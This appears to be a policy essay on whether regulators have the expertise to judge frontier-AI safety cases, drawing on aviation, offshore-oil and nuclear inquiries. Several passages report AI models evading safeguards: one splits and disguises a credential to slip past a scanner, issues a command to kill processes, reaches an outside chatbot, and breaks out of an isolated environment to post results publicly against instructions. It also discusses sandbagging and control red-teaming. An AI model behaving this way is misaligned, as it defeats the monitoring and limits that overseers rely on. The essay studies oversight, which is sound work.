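The template also accepts indirect evidence of effort, including audits of the company's quality management. An uninformed reviewer may give such evidence too much weight, because a certificate is much easier to understand than a thousand transcripts of failed break-ins.

To check for sandbagging, the template suggests training the model on examples of successful attacks, since a model would probably find it hard to hide an ability while learning from worked solutions. This can fail if the examples don't suit the model. If a developer reports a low score even after this training, the result may sound convincing, but an experienced reviewer would ask whether the same training had ever exposed a model that researchers had deliberately taught to hide an ability. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought sandbagging very unlikely in the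 models of the time, but a reviewer in 2026 should take it more seriously because recent models can often tell when they are being tested.

Of the six claims, only the last clearly requires experience found mainly at the developers. The others require knowledge of real attacks, experimental design, incident response or public policy, and governments can find people with these skills elsewhere. But the regulator needs all of this expertise for the same review, since one false claim can invalidate the whole argument.

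Goemans and colleagues note that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and they suggest giving each a probability instead. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each of claims 2 to 6, and the claims are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The model could still be safe if one of them were false, but a reviewer who approved each claim because it was probably true could overlook that the argument as a whole is much less certain than any one claim.

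### Arguments about safeguards and good conduct

In September 2026, *Path to Astra* reported that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore can't argue that Astra is incapable of serious cyberattacks. It has to argue that safeguards will stop the model from causing harm (a control argument), that the model will behave well even though it could cause harm (a trustworthiness argument), or both.

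Control arguments are harder to review partly because the evidence depends on how good the attackers were. In January 2025 researchers at the UK institute and Redwood Research, an American nonprofit, published *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, about an AI agent that works inside a company and might try to steal the company's data. A red team creates a version of the agent that tries to steal data and tests it against the safeguards in a simulation. If it fails, either the safeguards are strong or the red team was weak, and the report could look much the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to know what a good red team would have tried.

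The reviewer also has to interpret failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model that kept finding ways around restrictions. When a scanner blocked the model for using a login credential, it split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them later. OpenAI built a monitor that follows whole sessions instead of single actions, then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

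One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill in its part of the system, which timed out before it could run. The "low severity" rating may be fair, since the damage would probably have stayed within one workspace. But an experienced engineer would ask whether the rating was based on what the command could have done or on its failure to run. The replay also covered only the kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI already knew about.

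Developers usually rely on several safeguards at once. OpenAI describes four layers: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring it. If each layer stops 90% of the dangerous actions that reach it, and the layers fail independently, one in 10,000 gets through all four. But if a single weakness defeats all four layers 1% of the time, about one in 100 gets through, roughly 100 times as many. A reviewer needs to understand the system in detail to find such a weakness.

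An official who asks only whether a developer's monitoring works could miss a slow response to its alerts, as an incident on 20 September 2026 shows. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a misconfigured internet address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job.

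OpenAI now automatically stops a research job if it detects that a model has reached the internet, and it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 35 seconds start with the order, so a reviewer would still have to ask how often the monitoring misses a breach.

Trustworthiness arguments are harder still, because the developer has to show how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tested, and the model may have behaved well in tests because it recognised them. Buhl and colleagues expect such arguments to rely increasingly on evidence from inside the model or from its training, which developers do not understand well. In 2025 the UK institute published a sketch of one possible argument, based on training models to debate each other. One of its claims is that a model that does well in these debates will be mostly honest. Very few people could check that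 claim properly, because doing so requires understanding unsettled theory as well as experience of training models. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI accepts that it can't yet rely on a model's alignment alone to prevent harm.

A reviewer also has less room for error once a model has passed the danger level. If a model scores 2 and the danger level is 10, the developer can get several details wrong and still reach the right conclusion. Above the danger level there is no such margin, and one overlooked way around the safeguards may be enough for a disaster.

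### What developers now produce

Most of what developers publish falls short of a safety case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is a company-wide policy for the models subject to California's act and the EU's AI Act, not an argument that a particular system is safe.

OpenAI has since moved closer to safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

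OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes how this fits into the company's decisions. A model starts in isolated research and may then go to staff for everyday work, and finally to the public. Before each move, the model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review, and OpenAI can stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

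Starting before release is a clear improvement on the 2024 template, which was designed for deployment decisions. It is also closer to the practice of older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to British nuclear regulation in 1965 and describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they decommission the system. Buhl and colleagues note that nuclear regulators often comment on early drafts. An AI regulator that did this would see some of the problems that staff fix before the final report, which may leave them out.

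OpenAI writes the safety case, sets the standard and makes the decision, which is the weakness of its arrangement. It has started to allow outside assessors, but none of them is a regulator with the power to refuse.

### What a reviewer's mistakes would cost

If developers submit 2,000 systems to a regulator over many years and 5% are unsafe, there are 100 unsafe systems and 1,900 safe ones. If the regulator wrongly rejects 5% of the safe systems, it rejects 95 of them and approves the other 1,805.

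Without any review, 5% of approved systems would be unsafe. A weak reviewer who catches half of the unsafe systems approves the other 50, which make up about 2.7% of the 1,855 systems approved. A strong reviewer who catches 90% approves only 10 unsafe systems, or about 0.55% of the total approved. The weak reviewer therefore cuts the unsafe share nearly in half, and the strong one cuts it by about nine-tenths.

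Weak review also makes rejections less credible. The weak reviewer rejects 145 systems, and 95 of them, about two-thirds, are safe. Companies would have good grounds to complain, and ministers might start to overrule the regulator even when it was right. Even the strong reviewer is wrong in about half of its rejections, because safe systems are so much more common than unsafe ones.

These numbers are invented, and real systems don't divide neatly into safe and unsafe. The calculation also assumes a reviewer has the same chance of catching every flaw, which is probably too optimistic.

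### Missing the same flaws as the developer

Developers fix most of the flaws they find before submitting a safety case, so the flaws that reach the regulator are mainly ones the developers missed. A reviewer who relies on the developer's evidence will also find these flaws hard to see.

Suppose developers built 400 unsafe systems. In 320 of them, the flaw was visible in the developers' test results, and in the other 80 the tests could not reveal it. The developers caught 300 of the visible cases and withheld those systems. That leaves the same 100 unsafe submissions as before, but 80 of them have flaws that don't appear anywhere in the evidence.

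| Reviewer | Visible flaws caught (of 20) | Hidden flaws caught (of 80) | Share of approved systems that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of visible flaws | 18 | 0 | 4.3% |
| Catches every visible flaw | 20 | 0 | 4.2% |
| Catches 90% of visible flaws and runs a new test that finds half of the hidden ones | 18 | 40 | 2.3% |

The reviewer who catches 90% of visible flaws might do very well in a training exercise with errors planted in the documents, but in real reviews would catch only 18 of 100 unsafe systems. The public would be little safer than with no review. Reading the developer's evidence more carefully would barely help. Running a different test would help a lot, but the reviewer still needs expertise to think of it.

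OpenAI's persistent model had a flaw that the company's tests missed. In one internal evaluation, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its isolated environment and then posted them publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at such barriers. OpenAI discovered the problem by letting staff use the model under supervision. It says that its existing pre-deployment tests had not captured this kind of behaviour, so a regulator that read only those test results would probably have missed it too.

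In practice, whether a flaw is visible depends partly on who reviews the evidence. A fresh reader can sometimes see a problem that the people who collected the evidence have stopped noticing, as METR did with Anthropic's employee survey. But a reviewer who learned the job from the same colleagues at the same company is more likely to share their blind spots. Hiring a developer's former employees may therefore make a regulator more skilled but also make its errors more like the developer's.

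### How far experts agree

A regulator could try to improve its judgement by hiring experienced AI safety researchers, but they may disagree with each other. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for safety research, and also measured how consistently people judge them.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussion, their preferences matched an estimated 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. After the discussion, agreement was 68% among judgements that researchers felt strongly about. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

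For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimated human agreement at 77%. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that the researchers preferred 60% of the time. With so few pairs, its score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it may have done little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

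The 77% figure overstates how often experts agree in general, because Baig and colleagues removed the closest and least confident comparisons. The 53% figure may understate it, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, according to a calculation by a commenter on the forum version of *TASTE*. A regulator's staff would have weeks to review a safety case. Experts who agree can also both be wrong, and choosing the more promising research idea is a different task from finding a flaw in an argument.

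The study is therefore weak evidence about safety case review, but it suggests that one expert's opinion is a poor basis for a decision. The discussions seem to have helped, at least by letting people catch each other's misreadings. A regulator could easily do the same by having two reviewers read each case separately and then debate it. It would also be unwise to leave the judgement to a current AI model, at least where there is no clear right answer.

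### Safety cases or specific rules

A regulator that doubts its ability to judge safety cases could instead write specific rules, such as a list of required tests. Buhl and colleagues compare the two approaches.

| | Specific rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of system | Rules may be out of date | The developer can choose suitable methods, but the regulator must judge unfamiliar ones |
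| Incentive to improve | Little reason to do more than the rules require | Developers can propose better practices |
| Cost to the regulator | High when it writes and updates the rules, lower when it checks compliance | High for every review |
| Cost to the developer | Often lower, unless the rules are badly chosen | Often higher, with less legal certainty |
| Gaming | Developers can exploit loopholes | A weak case may pass a subjective review |
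| Regulatory capture | Companies can lobby the people who write the rules | Reviewers have more room to do favours and may depend on the industry for knowledge |
| Public scrutiny | Rules are usually public and fairly short | Safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret |

Buhl and colleagues conclude that safety cases suit frontier AI better, mainly because the technology changes quickly and the few developers can afford the cost. They don't think either approach is clearly less open to capture or gaming.

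For a regulator short of experts, rules have the advantage of needing less expert time than safety cases, which experts must review each time. A government could borrow a dozen of the best people for three months to write a rule and then have less experienced staff enforce it for every developer. But if AI models' hacking ability doubles every few months, a rule about which hacking test to run may be obsolete within a year, and experts will have to rewrite it.

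Regulatory capture seems a greater danger with safety cases because so few companies build frontier systems. The same reviewers would negotiate with the same few safety teams several times a year, usually in private. An official who approved the last three cases may find it awkward to reject the fourth on grounds that also applied to those. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review cases, explain individual decisions, or submit to audits. These measures would help outsiders notice favouritism, although companies will want to keep some of the reasons for decisions secret.

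Rules and safety cases can also be combined. Buhl and colleagues propose specific rules for well-understood risks and safety cases for the rest. As frontier systems advance, the regulator could turn the best practices from earlier cases into rules for later systems of similar ability. Rules could also make safety cases easier to judge. If every developer had to state the basic details of its tests, a junior official could send back an incomplete case before an expert reviewed it.

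Buhl and colleagues also mention a more cautious first step, which is to require developers to submit safety cases without giving the regulator power to penalise them or restrict a release. The regulator's staff could practise on real cases before anyone relied on their conclusions. But developers may put less work into a document that can't delay their product.

### Refusing what the regulator cannot follow

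The best reply to worries about expertise is that a safety case system puts the burden of proof on the developer. An official who can't follow the developer's argument can reject it without finding the flaw, and the company then has to explain itself better or run another test.

This lets a regulator make up for some lack of skill with caution. In the example of 2,000 submissions, a less skilled reviewer could reject every case that seems at all doubtful. If that reviewer caught 90 of the 100 unsafe systems, as many as the strong reviewer did, but rejected half of the safe ones, 950 safe systems would be wrongly rejected instead of 95. Some of those might have helped to cure diseases or fix security flaws. If an unsafe system could kill thousands of people, rejecting so many safe ones may be justified for a while, but a government under pressure from industry is unlikely to keep doing so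 for long.

The burden of proof protects the regulator only when its staff realise that they don't understand an argument. An official who is confused by an argument about sandbagging can refuse it, but one who reads a clear, well-organised argument with a hidden flaw will feel no confusion and will approve it. Developers would soon learn which explanations satisfy reviewers, and might work on making their cases easier to accept instead of making their systems safer. In the worst case, the regulator would reject honest developers who describe their doubts in detail and approve those who leave them out.

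A company could also challenge a refusal in court, where "we did not understand it" may be a weak defence if the company's engineers say that any competent reviewer would have. The law could help by requiring safety cases to be comprehensible to the regulator's own staff. Officials could then require evidence for the exact step they couldn't follow, such as the move from 2 practice networks to a claim about real water companies. Asking for that evidence takes much less expertise than proving the step wrong.

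This works only if the law puts the burden of proof on the developer. The EU, California and New York all let developers release a model without a regulator's approval, so an official there who can't follow a developer's argument can't block the release for that reason alone.

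## What happened in other industries when reviewers knew less than the companies?

Regulators of airliners, oil platforms and nuclear reactors have long been able to withhold approval, but some have still approved things that killed people. After the worst accidents, official inquiries reconstructed what the companies knew, what the reviewers saw and how the reviewers interpreted it. These inquiries are a biased sample, because governments seldom investigate a review that went well, but they are much more detailed than anything available about AI.

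### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had touched a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system. Engineers had fitted the pipe in about 1969, and two later modifications increased the danger.

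The aircraft's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000, according to passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of a government inquiry, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident.

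BAE Systems knew the most about the Nimrod's design, but the people who flew and repaired the aircraft knew the most about its condition after more than 30 years. According to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), none of those people helped write the safety case, and very few at the Nimrod's home base knew there was one.

The reviewers also missed that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", which took no engineering knowledge to see. The hazard that destroyed the aircraft carried both labels. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave a misleading impression at the handover meetings in 2004 and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. But the reviewers had the reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ signed off without reading any of them.

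Expertise mattered more afterwards, when the ministry's team had to decide how serious the remaining hazards were. The team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project, and it rated the risk of this fire "Tolerable". Nearly everyone involved also assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI reviewer could easily make the same mistake after a developer's first four models had caused no trouble.

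The government accepted almost all of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations and created a Military Aviation Authority. He did not want to abolish safety cases, which he later called "invaluable" when people use them properly, but he wanted shorter documents called "risk cases", which the armed forces would write themselves with help from air and ground crews. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) said that an organisation that outsources work must remain an "intelligent customer", able to think for itself about what it is buying.

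### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces both crashes to software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A single faulty sensor triggered MCAS on each flight. On the Indonesian flight, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the pilots lost control.

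The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. The law lets the FAA delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's own employees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, later examined this arrangement. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that Boeing's unit for the delegated work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, only 24 of them engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme, and some of them were new to the job.

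MCAS began as a fairly mild system for rare high-speed turns. Boeing then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but did not update some of the certification documents to describe the change. The review team found that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS", but the information reached it in fragments that went to different groups. Boeing's analysis of what would happen if the system failed reached the FAA too late to affect the design, and only as a summary, while the details stayed in Boeing's internal files.

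The FAA was missing facts, and a shortage of experienced people helped keep it uninformed. At first it kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, but it later delegated that review to Boeing. The team thought FAA engineers would probably have got the design changed if they had been involved.

Part of the problem was visible to the FAA, because Boeing had relied on the FAA's own guidance. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS acted by mistake. In that time the stabiliser, moving at 0.27 degrees a second, would shift by only about one degree, which a pilot should be able to overcome. But the four-second figure came from instructions for test pilots, who know which fault is coming, and the team could find no studies that supported it. In a NASA study, airline pilots took much longer to respond, even to faults they expected. The FAA had very few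 specialists in how people and machines interact, and they were the staff most likely to have questioned the figure.

Boeing's probability calculation had a problem that an official checking only the arithmetic would have missed. A "hazardous" failure of MCAS had to have a probability of no more than one in ten million. Boeing met this limit by multiplying the chance of a system failure by one in a thousand, the probability it used for the aircraft flying in certain unusual conditions. The system itself then needed a failure rate of only about one in 10,000. The multiplication was correct, but the team said that the approach was not standard and that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests. In both crashes, the faulty sensor set off MCAS soon after an ordinary take-off.

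The House committee's Democratic staff blamed the FAA's weak oversight on regulatory capture. The review team was more restrained but found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, and company procedures that discouraged them from contacting FAA engineers directly. Even a delegated expert with all the necessary knowledge may be badly placed to use it.

Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the aircraft had complied with the regulations. This weakens the case for writing specific rules as a way to avoid the expertise problem. Hart, the review team's chairman, told a Senate committee that rules will not cover every situation in a complex system, so complying with all of them does not ensure safety (Hart (2019), in *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee*). He also expected regulators to delegate more because they find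 it increasingly difficult to hire and keep leading technologists.

The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. In its review of the repairs, the FAA (2021) listed reliance on one sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including about software that can move the controls without the pilot. It still allowed manufacturers' employees to act for the FAA, but gave the agency more say over which ones.

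### North Sea oil after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before and missed the weaknesses in how shifts passed on such information. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, considered the government's inspections too superficial to be of much use as a test of safety. The inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production and was persistently short of inspectors.

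After Cullen's report in 1990, the government moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, a specialist regulator with no role in promoting oil. Under regulations made in 1992, every operator had to submit a safety case, and by the end of November 1995 no installation could operate unless the regulator had accepted its case.

In *Explaining "Safety Case"*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2012) draws on British and Australian experience to describe what makes a safety case system work. Operators need a systematic way to manage hazards, and they must argue their case to a competent, independent and well-funded regulator. They must also involve their workers and accept a general legal duty to reduce risk.

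Hopkins says that many governments have passed safety case legislation and assumed that was enough. He warns that without a high level of expertise, the review becomes a formality. His example is the Nimrod aircraft, whose safety case no external regulator examined. He says inspectors must also visit the site to check that the precautions described in the safety case exist and work. He concludes that regulators must be able to "talk as equals to company risk managers", and that governments will have to pay them much more than regulatory staff usually earn.

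Workers can supply some of the knowledge that inspectors lack. Inspectors who visit an offshore site must consult the workers' elected representatives, who may know that a valve sticks or that nobody follows a certain procedure. Unions often complain that companies and regulators handle this consultation badly.

The general duty also helps the regulator by letting it judge one company's precautions against another's. An operator must reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which courts usually take to mean adopting a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If one company uses better fire protection than another, an inspector can require the second to justify not doing the same. Hopkins credits this with making fire protection standards higher on British rigs than in the Gulf of Mexico.

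He contrasts it with a dispute after an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City. In 2009, US officials proposed to fine the company another $87 million, partly because its relief valves didn't meet an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommended practice and that most existing refineries didn't meet it either. Under a general duty, the argument would have been about whether better valves were reasonably practicable.

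No accident in British waters has killed as many people on an installation since Piper Alpha. This is encouraging but limited evidence that safety cases work. Production began in 1967, so there was one disaster on this scale in the 28 years before the safety case rules took full effect in November 1995. At the same rate, the chance of having none in the 31 years since then would be about 33% (e to the power of −31/28). Equipment has also improved in that time for reasons unrelated to safety cases.

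### How nuclear regulators keep their experts

Nuclear regulators have had to compete with the industry for a small pool of specialists, and one way to afford them is to charge the industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, and bills many of them roughly $300 an hour for staff time spent on their cases. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation also recovers nearly all its costs from the industry. A regulator funded this way can grow when companies bring it more work. The companies can't threaten to withhold the money, because the law requires them to pay.

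More funding does not help if civil service rules keep salaries low. In the late 2000s, Britain's nuclear inspectorate was short of inspectors when the government wanted companies to build new reactors. An official review recommended giving it more independence and freedom over pay, and in 2014 it became a public corporation outside the civil service. The UK's AI institute has stayed inside the civil service and negotiated exceptions to the pay rules.

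Since the late 1970s the American commission has also based inspectors at the plants, usually at least two per site. They work there full time, attend meetings and talk to the operators every day. Collins learned to follow gravitational wave physics through this kind of contact, and it should teach an inspector which of the plant's written procedures people take seriously. An inspector may also come to identify with the plant's staff, so the commission has limited each posting to about seven years.

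Inspectors on site can still miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick was holding back the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant throughout, and there had been signs of a leak for years. In late 2001, the commission's staff drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection, but they agreed to let it run until February. The commission's inspector general later concluded that they did so in large part to spare the company expense, though the commission's chairman disputed this.

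Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials rotated through it every few years, often too quickly to become experts. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament found that the regulators depended on the power companies' superior knowledge and had come to serve their interests. Japan created a new regulator in 2012, largely barred its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, and in 2014 merged it with a body of technical specialists.

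### Do safety cases work?

None of these accidents shows the effect of expertise alone. The Nimrod's reviewers did not read the material they had, the FAA did not receive the information it needed, and the American nuclear staff backed down on a shutdown they had good reason to want. Figures comparing accident rates with and without safety cases would help, but hardly any exist.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". They work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method, so they are unlikely to be biased against it. They found that reports of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. The main study of effectiveness relied on earlier publications and on interviews with people describing their own work.

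Better evidence would be hard to get. Companies rarely publish their safety cases or share data about them, and nobody will pay to develop the same reactor twice, once with a safety case and once without. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety practices lack such evidence too. They think it very unlikely that safety cases have no effect, since preparing one uses money that engineers could have spent on other safety work. The useful question is therefore whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, such as detailed standards for each industry.

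Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. Her main worry, set out in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), is confirmation bias. A safety case is an argument for why a system is safe, and people who set out to make that argument tend to look for evidence that supports it. In a 2014 thread headed *NYTimes* on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised another of her points, that a safety case can draw the regulator into the same mindset as the people presenting it.

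Peter Ladkin replied by asking why, if this bias was such a problem, it did not badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf. Five years later, the failure of the 737 MAX made his example look much less reassuring, although missing information also contributed to that failure.

Habli and colleagues consider confirmation bias a credible objection, but reject the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Leveson's worry about confirmation bias seems especially serious when the reviewer knows less than the author. An expert can notice what a safety argument leaves out, but an official who is learning the subject from the document will probably also adopt the author's view of it. Haddon-Cave changed the name "safety case" to "risk case" to encourage authors to look for danger, but a new name may have little effect on a company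 that wants to sell its product.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports another criticism, that safety cases depend on the regulatory culture around them. British offshore inspectors and companies are used to discussing what is reasonable. The BP dispute suggests that American companies, which include most frontier developers, are more willing to argue over what a rule literally requires.

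Reviewers can't rely on calculation either. Goemans and colleagues suggested attaching a probability to each claim in an AI safety case. But a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found little evidence that any proposed way of calculating confidence in such arguments gives trustworthy results in practice. People who propose these methods usually support them with one example that gives a plausible answer. Multiplying the probabilities can still remind reviewers that small doubts add up, but a regulator shouldn't treat the result as a measurement.

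### How far the comparison with AI holds

The older industries had a lot of settled knowledge. Any aircraft engineer in 2004 would have agreed that fuel must not touch a 400-degree pipe, so the Nimrod's reviewers needed only to notice that it could. AI reviewers have few such facts. For example, nobody has established what score on a hacking test makes a model dangerous. The general duty that works well offshore is also weaker for AI, because an inspector can't easily hold a company to good practice before experts agree on what it is.

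The 737 MAX case suggests that this advantage disappears when engineers do something new. MCAS used a familiar part of the aircraft in a way the regulations were not written for, and the accepted figure for pilots' reactions turned out to have little evidence to support it. Most of a frontier model is new in the same way.

Reviewers in the older industries also had more time. Boeing's certification took nearly five years, from June 2012 to March 2017, and the FAA still lost track of one important change. An American nuclear inspector may spend seven years getting to know the same reactors. A reviewer of a frontier model may have a few weeks, and the developer may replace the model before the reviewer knows it well.

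Aviation regulators have learned from accidents which of their assumptions were wrong. Before the 737 MAX, airliners had about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and investigators could usually recover the flight recorders and publish their findings. No AI system has yet caused a comparable disaster, so reviewers have to learn from lesser incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which California's act did not require the developer to report.

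Some differences favour AI regulators. They have only a few frontier developers to oversee and don't have to inspect thousands of parts suppliers. If the UK institute divided its 100 or so technical staff evenly among five developers, each would get about 20, close to the 24 engineers the FAA had for Boeing. Those 24 were probably too few, but they had to cover five aircraft programmes and a vast amount of hardware.

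AI is also far easier to test than aircraft. Regulators can't crash airliners to test them, and simulators leave things out. Boeing's engineering simulator, for example, did not reproduce the force pilots need to turn the stabiliser by hand. AI testers can run the real model as often as their budget allows. To be 95% confident that something happens less than once in ten million attempts, they would need about 30 million attempts without seeing it. That is a lot, but the UK institute has already reported one set of tests with 1.8 million attempts. Reviewers who can test on this scale don't have to rely on the company's evidence, and may find flaws that neither side had thought of.

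Test results mean little if the tests don't resemble real use, or if the model detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The cars passed for years, until researchers measured their exhaust on ordinary roads. Regulators could similarly compare an AI model's test results with what it does for real users, but developers hold nearly all the records of that use.

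## What could narrow the gap, and at what cost?

A law could make developers hand over records of what their models do for real users, but a regulator would still need people who can interpret those records. Proposals for closing the gap differ in whether they would mainly give regulators facts, skill or judgement.

| Remedy | What it mainly supplies | Where somebody has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| A legal right of access to models and staff | Facts | The EU's AI Act, mainly for models and documents |
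| Better pay and faster hiring | Skill | The UK institute |
| Staff on loan between developers and government | Judgement | The US Digital Service, which hired technology workers for short terms from 2014 |
| Inspectors inside companies | Facts and judgement | American nuclear plants |
| Third-party assessors | Skill | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
| Pooled work among institutes | Skill | The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 |
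| AI tools for reviewers | Speed, and some skill | The UK institute's software for searching transcripts |

### A right to see models and question staff

American and British testers still depend on developers' consent. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would change this in the United States by requiring developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to an Energy Department programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

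Three newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors released the text as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

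Companies can object that each extra person with access increases the risk of theft. Testers could reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and equipment, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, but then the company may be able to see the government's secret tests.

A right of access is more useful if it also covers staff, since METR's interviews at Anthropic produced explanations that were missing from the data. But a law can more easily make staff answer questions than make them candid. An engineer whose words might end up in a lawsuit will probably bring a company lawyer and answer only the question asked.

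Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the FAA generally does not fine people for accidental violations that they report promptly. An AI regulator could make a similar promise to engineers who point out a weak test, while still holding the company responsible for any harm.

### What the experts would cost

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* says that new PhDs who join AI companies frequently earn twice the pay cap for most US government workers. Senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. The cap is just under $200,000, so to match these offers the government would have to pay about $400,000 a year for a new PhD and about $1 million or more for a senior researcher.

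At those rates, the US centre's $10 million budget would pay for only ten senior researchers. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for the centre, according to LawAI. That could pay for 30 senior researchers and 70 new doctorates, with $42 million left for computing, secure offices and other staff. A rich country can afford this, though ministers might struggle to defend paying senior researchers two and a half times the US president's salary.

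Faster hiring is cheaper. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends competitive pay and special powers to hire outside the normal civil service process. Khan (2026), of the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, warns that such powers don't close the pay gap by themselves. Her paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, comments on OpenAI's legislative framework of the same name.

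Companies can always raise their offers, but governments don't have to hire every researcher they compete for. According to the laboratory proposal, many top researchers in industry have looked for university jobs, despite drastically lower salaries, because they want more research freedom. That preference helps a research institute recruit more than it helps a regulator. A regulator could give its reviewers time for their own research, but it would then need more reviewers.

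### Closeness and independence

Khan argues that a credible government testing body has to hire people who have worked at frontier developers, because few others have the expertise. She considers a revolving door almost unavoidable and recommends rules to limit the damage, such as barring new officials from decisions about their former employers and making departing officials wait before joining a developer.

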